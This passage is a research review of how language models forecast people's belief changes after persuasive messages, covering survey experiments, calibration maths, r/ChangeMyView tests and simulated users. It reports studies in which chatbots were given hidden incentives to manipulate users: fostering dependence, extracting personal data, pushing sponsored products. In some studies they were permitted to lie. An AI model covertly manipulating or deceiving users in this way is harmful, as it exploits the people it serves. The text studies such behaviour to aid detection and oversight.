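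Vivalt's models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and they did so about that often. The ranges were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Among the human forecasters studied by DellaVigna and Vivalt, by contrast, greater confidence went with less accurate forecasts. A chatbot with the models' ability could detect when its forecast of a reply's effect was little more than a guess.

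The models' predictions also tended to be more accurate when the research plans were longer. A model in a conversation usually has a good description of the message, because it wrote the message, but a poor description of the audience.

### Training on past experiments

A developer could try to improve these forecasts by training a model on how people responded in earlier experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built a dataset for this, SocSci210, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They used it to fine-tune (train further) Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model with public weights.

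Training moved the model's predicted answers 26% closer to the distribution of people's real answers on experiments it had never seen (36% in a later version of the paper). The trained model beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, by 13%. The improvement from training was 71% when the model trained on some groups from an experiment and predicted the others. Much of what it learned therefore seems to be specific to the experiment, such as how people tend to answer a particular question.

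These percentages measure how well the model reproduces people's answers, not how well it predicts the difference between two groups, which is what forecasting persuasion requires. Since Li and Ji found that more realistic answers can come with less accurate predictions of effects, SocSci210 is only weak evidence that training would improve forecasts of belief change. A better test would train a model on measured effects and score its predictions of the effects in new experiments.

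Correcting a model's forecasts, for instance by halving them, takes less work than changing the model. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that this works only if the relationship between the model's predictions and people's behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. A correction learned from one-paragraph survey messages might be wrong for a ten-minute argument, and the only way to find out would be to measure the effects of some of these longer arguments.

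### Field experiments and behaviour

In survey experiments, people report what they think right after they read something. Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, often without their knowing about the study. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy.

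The results varied widely around that average. They were either heavily skewed or split into two clusters, and the system had particular trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, a paper on predicting survey answers, adds that the system used GPT-4 and did worse on studies about gender or in non-Western countries. People might also argue with a chatbot about these subjects. Because the experiments came from well-known papers, GPT-4's training data may have included some of the results, so 78% could be too high.

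Newer models may have fewer of these problems. Vivalt's sample includes real policies, such as school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, whose results the models could not have read. But behaviour seems harder to simulate than opinion. Li and Ji found a larger gap between how realistic the simulations were and how accurately they predicted effects when the outcome was something people did. The models appeared to infer changes in behaviour from changes in attitudes, which goes wrong whenever a message changes one much more than the other, such as when it improves someone's opinion of a charity but doesn't lead them to donate.

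### Why averages are easier to predict

In a large group, most of the changes in people's ratings that have nothing to do with the message cancel out. Suppose individual belief shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and an experiment has 1,000 people in each of two groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups' average shifts is

√(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000) ≈ 0.9 points.

Suppose a forecaster knows the true average effect of every message, and these effects have a standard deviation of 3 points across messages. The correlation between the forecasts and the measured averages will be about 3/√(3² + 0.9²), or 0.96. If the forecaster uses the same numbers to predict the belief shifts of single readers, the correlation drops to 3/√(3² + 20²), or 0.15, even though the forecaster knows just as much. A correlation of 0.85 for averages therefore can't be compared directly with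 a correlation for individuals.

Averaging also helps the forecast. If one simulated participant is too easily persuaded and another is too stubborn, their errors cancel. The same happens when researchers pool many people's guesses, which is one reason pooled forecasts can do well when most of the individual forecasters do badly. But averaging removes only errors that differ from case to case. If every simulated participant is twice as persuadable as a real person, simulating a million of them will give a precise estimate that is about twice the real effect.

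A high correlation can also come from differences between experiments. Suppose three messages about an obscure tax have effects of 9, 10 and 11 points, because few people have an opinion on it, and three messages about abortion, where people are harder to persuade, have effects of 1, 2 and 3. A forecaster predicts 21, 20 and 19 for the tax messages and 5, 4 and 3 for the abortion messages. Five of the six predictions are too high, and the order is backwards within each topic. The correlation across all six messages is still 0.95, because the forecaster correctly predicts smaller effects for abortion than for the tax.

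The archive of 70 experiments has about seven effects per experiment, so some of GPT-4's success probably came from recognising which experiments would have large effects. The megastudies have about 40 effects each, so the correlations there depend more on comparing treatments within a study, and GPT-4's were lower. The megastudies may also have been harder for other reasons, so the difference doesn't show how much of the original correlation came from comparing experiments. But the lower correlations are consistent with the poor results of the campaign professionals, who often had to compare messages about the same issue. Those messages came from working campaigners, so their effects may also have been too similar for anyone to rank well.

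### What this means for one conversation

When a model talks to one person, the average effect of a reply is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, and recent results suggest that models can estimate such averages fairly well. But the effect on that person may be very different. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that a reply will move similar users by 6 points on average, and the individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 27% of these users would move in the opposite direction, and about 16% would move more than 16 points in the predicted direction.

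Knowing more about the user should narrow this range, but models aren't yet very good at using such information. According to *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviews, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 re-run 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as it would if an argument worked better on older people.

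Models can also give too much weight to personal information. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. A chatbot that uses a user's age and party might therefore make a worse forecast than one that ignores them. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that even models built to imitate particular people from detailed data about them don't yet reproduce those people's views.

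Another difference is that everyone in a group in a typical survey experiment reads the same text, so there is a measured average to compare the forecast with. A chatbot writes its reply for one user in the middle of a conversation, and nobody else may read it. A developer can therefore check forecasts for these replies only in batches, as in the earlier example of 400 conversations.

Forecasts are also more useful to a company than to any one of its users, because the company can average them over many conversations. If a chatbot's forecasting errors are independent of one another, they will nearly cancel over 10,000 conversations, giving the company a good estimate of how much its product is changing beliefs overall. But if every forecast is double the real effect, the average will be too, so the company would first need to measure the real effects in a sample of conversations.

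## Predicting how one person will respond

Errors that cancel out across many people don't cancel when the forecast is for one person. A forecaster that knows a message's average effect on a thousand readers still has to work out whether this reader will move 30 points, stay put or become more stubborn. In the most useful test so far, Shen and colleagues had four models predict how people's beliefs shifted after a chatbot gave them everyday advice. They designed the experiment around PUPPET, their taxonomy of emotional manipulation. Two other studies use the forum r/ChangeMyView, where the outcome is only whether someone's view changed.

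### The PUPPET experiment

The 1,035 participants came from the US and the UK, and 72% of them used AI frequently or daily. Each chose a question people might ask a chatbot about education or work, money, digital privacy, health or relationships. They filled in a long questionnaire about themselves and rated a statement related to their question, such as "AI can provide emotional support", from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

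In four of the six versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive. The harmful incentives were to make the user dependent on the chatbot, normalise overwork, extract personal data, sell sponsored products or steer the user towards a particular worldview. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as quietly promoting cheaper alternatives instead of a sponsored product. In the other two versions, GPT-4o had no incentive and gave balanced advice. In half of the versions, it also received the participant's questionnaire answers so that it could tailor its replies.

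At every turn in the four versions with an incentive, the software offered GPT-4o three randomly chosen tactics, such as guilt, scarcity or an appeal to authority. GPT-4o could use one or none.

Harmful incentives moved beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction, with or without the personal information. Prosocial incentives had no detectable effect in their intended direction, perhaps because many people already agreed with what GPT-4o was steering them towards. In the neutral versions, beliefs shifted by 1.4 points on average. When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the chatbot, beliefs moved by almost exactly the same amount.

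Individual shifts varied far more than these averages. The median shift was near zero, but the standard deviation was about 22 points, as large in the neutral versions as in the others. Much of the variation a forecaster has to predict here therefore has little to do with the hidden incentive. It could come from second thoughts, careless clicks or people's different reactions to ordinary advice.

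### Four models' forecasts

Shen and colleagues gave each model the statement, the participant's first rating and the transcript. The model wrote a few sentences about how the conversation had probably affected the participant, then predicted the second rating as a single number. These are after-the-fact estimates, since the transcript included the participant's replies.

| Forecaster | Correlation with actual shift | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Average error |
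|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 19.98 | 14.33 | −1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.92 | 16.55 | +2.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.26 | 15.87 | +2.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.29 | 15.64 | −0.13 |
| Always predict no change | undefined | at least 22.4 | 15.7–15.8 | not reported |

The last row is derived from the original results, which don't include it. Participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 or 15.8 points, regardless of direction (the study's appendices contain both figures), so a forecaster that always predicts no change would have that mean absolute error. GPT-4o's error is about 1.4 points lower, DeepSeek's is about 0.1 points lower, and Gemini's and Llama's are slightly higher.

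Predicting no change is hard to beat on this score because the median shift is roughly zero, and the median is the best constant guess when every point of error counts equally. Root mean squared error gives more weight to large misses, and on that measure all four models do better than "no change". They probably identify some of the people whose beliefs change a lot, but lose part of that advantage by predicting changes for people whose beliefs stay the same.

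Llama has the second-highest correlation and the largest errors. Its forecasts were 2.8 points too high on average, but removing that bias would only lower its root mean squared error from 21.9 to 21.7. Also correcting the spread of its forecasts would lower the error to about 20.2, close to GPT-4o's. Llama therefore resembles the exaggerating forecaster from the earlier example, which ranked people well but predicted shifts that were too spread out. The same corrections would lower GPT-4o's error by at most a tenth of a point.

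Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forecasts of belief change were too low on average, Gemini's and Llama's were too high, and DeepSeek's bias was too small to distinguish from zero. Their abstract nevertheless concludes that models systematically underestimate how much beliefs shift. A bias of one to three points matters little compared with the typical error of 20 points.

All four models are fairly old. A newer one might do better, but the study shows how much better it would have to be.

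### What a correlation of 0.46 is worth

If a forecaster's predictions have correlation *r* with the outcomes, the smallest root mean squared error that a straight-line correction can achieve is the standard deviation of the outcomes multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). For GPT-4o, that is

22.4 × √(1 − 0.46²) ≈ 19.9 points.

Always guessing the average shift would give an error of 22.4 points, so GPT-4o's forecasts reduce the typical error by only about 11%. If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% of people would be within about 33 points of the forecast. When the model forecasts a rise of 10 points, that range runs from a fall of 23 to a rise of 43, and about 31% of such users would move in the opposite direction.

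Ranking people is a little easier. Given two random participants, forecasts with this correlation put them in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This would be somewhat useful for choosing which conversations to review, but wouldn't help much in determining whether a particular user moved by 5 points or 25.

Forecasting errors shrink slowly as the correlation between predicted and actual changes rises. The correlation must reach 0.87 to halve the typical error that comes from guessing the average change for everyone. That may be impossible for any model, because some of the variation in people's ratings doesn't show up in the conversation. If the second rating contained random noise with a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, the highest possible correlation would be about 0.74. Nobody has measured this noise in the PUPPET experiment, but the large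 shifts after neutral conversations suggest it could be substantial.

### How much comes from the conversation

Shen and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the conversation contains real information about how beliefs will change. It may, but the models also had the first rating, which can predict a lot on its own. High first ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, partly because of regression to the mean and partly because a person at 95 has almost no room to go up.

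Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the ratings before and after the conversation both have a standard deviation of 28 points, and they correlate with each other at 0.68. The standard deviation of the shifts is then 22.4, as in the study, and the correlation between the first rating and the shift is

−√((1 − 0.68)/2) = −0.40.

In that case, a formula that used only the first rating would predict about as well as Gemini or DeepSeek with the whole transcript. The true figures could be quite different. But the published comparison doesn't include such a formula, so it can't show how much the transcript improved the models' forecasts.

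Recognising which version of GPT-4o someone had talked to would help less. The average shifts for the six versions differ little compared with how much individual shifts vary, so a forecaster that knew only the version would reach a correlation of about 0.2.

The forecasts seemed to work better in some versions than others. GPT-4o's correlation was highest, at 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful incentive and the user's personal information. All four models did worst when the chatbot had a prosocial incentive and the personal information, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that belief shifts are easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious.

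The evidence for this is thin, though it would be useful to anyone who wants to detect manipulation. Each version had only about 170 participants, so a correlation of 0.34 could easily be 0.20 or 0.47 in a larger sample. When the researchers compared the size of the errors, they found no significant differences between versions for three of the models. Llama was the exception because it predicted that harmful incentives would work better than they did.

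### Knowing more about the user

In a second round, the models also received each participant's age, income, education, work, hobbies, personality, moral values, life goals and attitudes to AI, which is far more than a chatbot usually knows about a new user. This information barely changed the correlations for GPT-4o (0.460 to 0.453), Llama (0.436 to 0.430) and Gemini (0.409 to 0.410). Only DeepSeek improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424.

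The profile consistently lowered the forecasts, by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average. This made the average forecast more accurate for the two models that had predicted too much shift and less accurate for the other two. It also slightly reduced the mean absolute error of all four models, as expected when forecasts move closer to "no change".

The models may have been bad at using the profiles. Or broad traits may reveal little about whether someone will change their mind on a narrow question after ten minutes, particularly once you have their first rating and have read their side of the conversation. The results can't separate these explanations. One test would be to fit a statistical model to the same profiles and see whether it predicts any better.

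Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, found a similarly small benefit from telling models people's age, sex, race and education. They asked models to estimate how strongly people in a conversation held certain beliefs, such as how satisfied they were with a negotiation or how much they liked a stranger they had just met on a video call. The personal details tended to help larger models a little and hurt smaller ones. The best model explained up to about 7% of the variation between people in one of the three sets of conversations, and only after the researchers rescaled its estimates using about 100 real examples.

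People weren't much better. On the video calls, the participants' own estimates explained 2.7% of the variation in how much their partner liked them, also after rescaling. Models averaged 0.5% on those calls, but they read only the first part of each long conversation. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 in the PUPPET experiment corresponds to about 21% of the variation, though it had the advantage of seeing each person's earlier rating.

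### Why manipulation detectors don't help

A developer could try using one of the many existing tools for detecting manipulative language instead of forecasting belief change. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o prompts from earlier research to score all 1,035 conversations. The prompts produced nine scores, covering lies, unethical persuasion strategies and mental manipulation, among other things.

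Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, too small to distinguish from zero. The ninth, a simple rating from 1 to 5 of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14.

These tools may still detect manipulation well, but a score for how manipulative a reply looks can't replace a forecast of how much it will change the user's beliefs. A guilt trip is manipulative even if the user ignores it, and a friendly suggestion to try the premium plan may change someone's mind without the tools flagging it.

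The contrast between 0.14 and 0.46 makes the forecasting models look better than they are. These models had the first rating and predicted both the direction and the size of each shift. The researchers compared the detectors mainly with the size of the shift, and the detectors' prompts weren't designed to use a starting belief. Much of the gap could come from the forecasting models' extra information.

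### Forecasting an unfinished argument

Freeborn and colleagues used 3,051 posts from r/ChangeMyView to test whether a model could predict a delta, the forum's badge for changing the poster's view. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked two Llama 3.1 models to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their opinion.

These are advance forecasts of the final outcome, but not always of the poster's response to a particular reply. By the time the discussion is cut off, the poster may already have answered several people, and those answers can show whether the poster is starting to change their mind.

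The method comes from Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, who tested models on eight kinds of conversation, including online sales, court hearings and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They also worked out how to rescale forecasts that a model writes as ordinary text. The procedure has three steps:

1. Convert the model's probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A forecast of 50% becomes 0, higher forecasts become positive and lower ones negative.
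2. Divide by a number τ, which makes the forecasts more or less extreme, and subtract a number β, which shifts them all up or down.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.

About 250 conversations with known outcomes are enough to choose τ and β. If they are 3 and 0.5, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 56%, 50% becomes 38%, and 20% becomes 28%. The forecasts become less extreme and lower on average but stay in the same order.

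In the 2024 study, rescaling raised GPT-4's skill score from 0.038 to 0.085 when the prompt included the outcome's overall frequency. A score of 0.085 means that its Brier score was 8.5% better than that of a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. GPT-4 also tended to be too optimistic. It underestimated the chance of bad endings, such as insults, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate, by about 11 percentage points on average. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that this optimism comes from training models to give answers that people like. If a model has the same bias about its own conversations, it will expect its appeals to succeed more often than they do.

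The Llama models started much further behind on r/ChangeMyView. Freeborn and colleagues tested a version with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as well as the 70-billion-parameter version, whose results appeared earlier as an example of a Brier score. Rescaling improved the smaller model's Brier score from 0.282 to 0.236 and its skill score from −0.222 to −0.022. Both models were still slightly worse than the reference forecast after rescaling, and the smaller model did better than the larger one both before and after.

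Part of the poor initial score comes from how the researchers converted the answers into probabilities. They treated a 10 as a forecast of 100% and a 1 as 0%, although an answer of 10 may only mean that success is very likely. A forecast of 100% for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

Rescaling raised F1, but the increase probably means little more than that the rescaled models learned to answer "yes" most of the time. F1 combines the share of predicted deltas that happened with the share of actual deltas that the model predicted. It rose from 0.555 to 0.776 for the larger model and from 0.637 to 0.765 for the smaller one. The skill scores imply that the reference forecast had a Brier score of about 0.231, which fits a sample in which roughly 64% of discussions ended in a delta. In such a sample, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.78.

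Language models often rank cases usefully but give probabilities that are consistently too high or too low for the whole task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, which tested models on 316 tasks of guessing one fact about a person or case from other facts, using data from surveys, medicine, finance and other fields. Rescaling works well when the ranking is useful. It works less well for predicting changes in belief, where the models don't seem to rank people very well.

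Ren and colleagues also found that a model's success on one question was a poor predictor of its success on another from the same dataset, and that the model's own estimates of how well it would do were unreliable. A forecaster that does well on career advice would therefore need separate testing on health advice.

### What the models miss in the text

Freeborn and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts by adding information about how people argued. They had a language model label each reply with any of ten argument strategies, and fitted statistical models that combined these labels with the original forecasts. Conceding a point and showing empathy were associated with more deltas, while challenging the poster's assumptions and changing the subject were associated with fewer.

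In a companion paper, Freeborn and colleagues describe a poster who prefers a well-paid, unpleasant job to a badly paid, enjoyable one. An unsuccessful reply opens by pointing out the problem with the poster's thinking. A successful reply first agrees that a raise from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make someone happier, then argues that extra money matters less once you are comfortable.

The combined models predicted better, which suggests that the original forecasts had missed useful cues. But some of the gain could have come just from fitting the models to real outcomes, which also corrects the level of the forecasts. The pattern also doesn't show that conceding a point causes people to change their minds. People may concede more often when the disagreement is already small, and Freeborn and colleagues can't rule out that politeness, length or the topic explains part of the pattern.

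### Judging a single reply

Chen and colleagues used the 3,016 pairs of replies described earlier for a harder test, in which recognising an open-minded poster doesn't help. The models never saw the poster's response, so their predictions are forecasts.

GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was still wrong about 41% of the time, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.178. In Vivalt's study, the same model was among the better forecasters of average effects. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a model can evidently be good at predicting the results of experiments without being good at picking out the reply that persuaded one particular person.

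All eight models made a similar number of mistakes, but some predicted that nearly every reply would change the poster's view, while others predicted that most would fail. The wording of the prompt also affected their predictions. In the main test, each model was a simulated user, prompted to play the poster and report whether the reply had changed "its" view. In a second test, each model made an observer forecast, reading the same texts as an outsider and predicting whether the poster's view had changed.

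| Model and prompt | Replies that earned a delta: judged persuasive | Replies that did not: judged persuasive | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% | 46% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% | 47% |

Gemini labeled about 80% of all replies persuasive when prompted to answer as the poster, but about 20% when prompted to answer as an observer. It was poor at distinguishing persuasive from unpersuasive replies under both prompts. A developer who relied on these percentages could conclude from the same replies that the chatbot persuades most users or few of them, depending on the prompt.

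The other seven models also became more sceptical as observers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is addressing them. A model that plays the poster faces the argument directly and gives in more easily. People tend to have the opposite bias and think others are easier to persuade than themselves.

The observer prompt brought the models' use of most textual cues closer to people's. When playing the role of the poster, the models greatly overestimated how hard it was to argue against long posts. They also expected people who often wrote "I" and "my" to be easier to persuade, but these words made no difference. The observer prompt made this second mistake worse.

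The models also misjudged how some features of a reply affected people. Confident wording helped to persuade people but had no detectable effect on the models' judgments. The models rated replies that used "we" and "our" as less persuasive, though these words had no clear relationship with success among people. The models also seemed to underrate emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters, but on average only 24% of the models judged them persuasive. Only about 1% of the replies, or roughly 60, were of this kind, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

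Taking a vote among several models probably wouldn't solve the problem. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, so even the pair that agreed least agreed more than the best model did with real posters. The models appear to share many of their errors, and a vote wouldn't remove those.

The labels make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A reply counts as unsuccessful if it didn't earn a delta directly, even if the poster was persuaded after a few more messages. Some posters may also have changed their minds without awarding a delta. A model that correctly recognised these arguments as persuasive would be scored as wrong.

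### Shifts that the chatbot didn't cause

None of these studies tests whether a model can forecast the effect of a reply, because none compares a forecast for one person with what that person would have believed without that reply. In the PUPPET experiment, a model scores just as well for predicting a shift that would have happened after any conversation. The pairs from r/ChangeMyView come closer because both replies address the same person, but nobody randomised the replies.

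The PUPPET experiment could support a better test without any new participants, because it includes neutral conversations. People who talked to a chatbot with a harmful incentive moved about 10 points on average, compared with 1.4 in the neutral conversations. Researchers could average a model's forecasts for each group and check whether the averages differ by a similar amount. They could then repeat the comparison among people with similar first ratings, to see whether the model predicts for whom the incentive worked best. A model could pass this test and still have errors of 20 points for individuals. It could also fail despite a correlation of 0.46, if its forecasts mostly reflected the tendency of people with extreme ratings to move back towards the middle.

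## Estimating belief turn by turn during a conversation

To find out which of ten replies changed a user's mind, or whether the user moved 20 points and then moved halfway back, someone has to estimate the user's belief after every message, because ratings taken only before and after the conversation show only the net change.

### What a running estimate needs

*Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, gives the problem a general form. At each turn *t* the user has a hidden state sₜ, which here is their belief. Two probabilities describe how it changes and how it shows:

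- p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the probability of each new state, given the previous state and the chatbot's last message, aₜ₋₁
- p(oₜ | sₜ), the probability that a user in that state writes the message oₜ

Suppose a user has rated the car ban at 40, and the chatbot forecasts that its first reply will raise this to 50. The user then expresses doubt, which suggests a rating closer to 44. If the chatbot gives equal weight to its forecast and the user's answer, its new estimate is 47, and the next forecast starts from there.

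The starting belief should come from the user. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, all six models failed to guess people's starting stances from their profiles and put too few people at the extremes. Even when the models were given the true starting stance, their predictions after one round of reading comments were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 16 to 23 points out of 100.

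Such errors can add up over many turns, which the same paper calls simulation drift. Its models changed their simulated beliefs more often than people did. An error of one point per turn in the direction of the argument adds up to 20 points after 20 turns. Random errors add up more slowly because they partly cancel. If each turn adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total after 16 turns has a standard deviation of 5 × √16 = 20 points. The paper predicts a risk of drift but did not measure it, because the experiment covered only a single step.

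Checking a running estimate of a person's belief requires ratings from that person. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well models track stances over 10 to 50 sessions, but writers and a language model produced the conversations, and annotators decided what the "user" believed.

### Belief ratings after every message

Moore and colleagues collected real ratings with PersuasionTrace, a web platform that asks participants after each message from the persuader how much they support a statement. GPT-5 was the persuader. It had to keep its messages under about 300 characters, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

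| Type of conversation | Number |
|---|---|
| Text, on a set statement | 32 |
| Text, on a decision in the participant's own life | 106 |
| Spoken, on a set statement | 24 |
| Text, with extra ratings of related beliefs | 84 |
| Control, on an unrelated topic | 9 |

Most of the conversations about personal decisions could run for up to ten turns, and the others lasted four. GPT-5 shifted beliefs more than the control conversations did in all three planned comparisons (set statements, personal decisions and speech). There were only nine control conversations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

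To study how beliefs changed during a conversation, Moore and colleagues used the 84 conversations with extra ratings, all about the statement "Social media are making people stupid." A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into two groups. Beliefs in one group barely changed, while beliefs in the other followed the pattern mentioned earlier, changing early and then partly reverting.

The researchers set the number of groups in advance, so the algorithm would have found two in any data. They also say that the groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall, so the grouping is weak evidence for two kinds of people. The early movement matters more for forecasting than the groups do. Suppose a user's ratings go from 40 to 52, 55, 53 and finally 50. A forecaster that adds 2.5 points per reply gets the final rating exactly right, but it is 9.5 points too low after the first reply and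 10 points too low after the second. It also predicts a rise after each of the last two replies, when the rating actually fell.

### A simulated user with explicit beliefs

Researchers often replace the participant with a simulated user, which is cheaper and can repeat a conversation from the same starting point. They usually prompt a language model to play the user, but Moore and colleagues built a simulated user that stores its beliefs as numbers in a Bayesian network. The network is a set of statements joined by arrows, with probabilities for how the truth of one statement affects the truth of another.

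To build each network, a language model lists four beliefs that would explain why people accept or reject the main statement. If the statement is about a basic income, one of these beliefs is that automation will soon make full employment impossible. A second model estimates how likely a random American adult is to hold each combination of beliefs, and these estimates become the network's probabilities. The links between beliefs are therefore a model's guesses about people and are not based on survey data.

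During the conversation, the simulated user handles each message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. It notes which beliefs each claim concerns, how relevant it is to them, which way it pushes, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility.
2. A formula updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model receives the updated beliefs and writes a short reply in character, without mentioning any numbers.

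The formula in the second step uses three quantities. The force φ depends on the claim's mix of logic, emotion and credibility, the relevance *r* runs from 0 to 1, and the direction *p* runs from 0 (against the persuader's goal) to 1 (for it). They combine as

f = (φ/3) × r and u = 2(p − 0.5).

If *u* is positive, the simulator multiplies the probability of every state in which the belief is true by L = 1 + f × u. If *u* is negative, it multiplies those probabilities by 1/(1 + f × |u|). It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

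Here is one update with invented numbers. The main statement is the car ban, which the simulated user supports at 40%, and the only related belief is that traffic fumes in the centre seriously harm people's health. The persuader writes, "Fumes put dozens of local children in hospital every year." Suppose φ = 1.5, r = 0.8 and p = 0.9. Then f = 0.4, u = 0.8 and L = 1.32.

| State | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
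|---|---|---|---|
| Fumes are harmful, supports the ban | 0.32 | 0.422 | 0.364 |
| Fumes are harmful, opposes the ban | 0.18 | 0.238 | 0.205 |
| Fumes are not harmful, supports the ban | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.069 |
| Fumes are not harmful, opposes the ban | 0.42 | 0.420 | 0.362 |

The belief that fumes are harmful rises from 50% to 57%. Support for the ban rises from 40% to 43%, although the message does not mention the ban.

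This design lets anyone inspect its assumptions, and some look doubtful. The formula gives a repeated claim its full force again, so repeating the sentence about fumes would add roughly another 3 points. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) assumes nearly the opposite. Its simulated users become permanently resistant to a strategy after the persuader has used it more than twice without progress. Both rules are design choices, and ratings from people who hear the same argument several times could show which is more accurate.

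It is also unclear how much weight to give appeals to the speaker's credibility. Moore and colleagues' published example makes the simulated user equally susceptible to logic, emotion and credibility. But among their real participants, more appeals to credibility were associated with smaller shifts in belief. On r/ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found that replies combining all three kinds of appeal succeeded most often, at 57%, compared with half of all replies in the sample. Neither study randomised the appeals.

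### How well the simulated user matches people

Moore and colleagues compared their simulated user with two plainly prompted ones. One replied and reported its belief, and the other also received the list of related beliefs and rated each one. The last three results in the table are in points out of 100, where lower is better.

| Test | Bayesian network | Plain prompt | Prompt with related beliefs | Real people |
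|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score | 81 | 64–65 | 64–65 | 80 |
| Error when replaying real people | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Difference between arguing for and against | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 | not tested |
| Extra movement from bare assertion | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 | not tested |

A language model assigned the human-likeness scores after reading the messages and the belief ratings, so the scores measure what looks human to a model, which isn't necessarily how people behave. The models that Chen and colleagues tested made many of the same errors, so a model acting as judge may also share the simulator's errors.

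The replay test is a better check because it uses real outcomes. Each simulated user started with the beliefs of one of the 84 participants who had discussed social media. The error averages three differences from the human results: final support for the statement, final related beliefs, and the change in those related beliefs. The Bayesian network beat the prompted models by less than 0.3 points, which Moore and colleagues call a pilot signal. The figure for real people comes from comparing each participant with others who started with similar beliefs. People who start with similar beliefs evidently end up with quite different ones, which limits how accurate any simulator can be. The test also mostly measures final beliefs, so it provides little evidence about accuracy after each turn.

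In the third test, GPT-5 argued for a statement with one simulated user and against it with another, and the two users started from mirrored beliefs. When GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, the belief of the user prompted with related beliefs rose from 1% to 93%. When it argued against this, the simulated user stayed at 99%. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* found a similar sensitivity to wording in Gemini 3 Flash. The model's simulated support for a basic income fell by 0.54 points on the five-point scale when the statement was worded in favour, and by 0.05 when it was worded against. Real people shifted by about the same amount under both wordings.

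The last test used a "naive" persuader that only declared the statement true or false each turn. This moved the prompted users more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the simulated user by 0.3 points, while the bare declaration moved it by 89. The Bayesian network did better, but largely by design, because its instructions don't count a bare assertion as logic, so the claim has little effect. The test assumes that people would ignore the naive persuader, but no real participant faced it.

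The choice of simulated user can change which persuader looks best. Moore and colleagues ranked the naive persuader against GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The naive persuader came first of the six with one prompted user, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. Gemini also looked much less persuasive with the Bayesian network. A developer who tested or trained a persuader on the prompted users could infer that repeating the conclusion is the best way to change someone's mind.

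### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

As a model reads a conversation, it computes numbers called activations, which may contain information about the user that it doesn't put into its answers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for example that the user has been persuaded.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained such a probe on about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful conversations written by GPT-4o. The activations came from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that only read the conversations. They then applied the probe after each turn in two other collections of conversations. In the first, GPT models played both sides. In the second, people tried to persuade others to donate to charity, and the outcome was whether the people being asked agreed.

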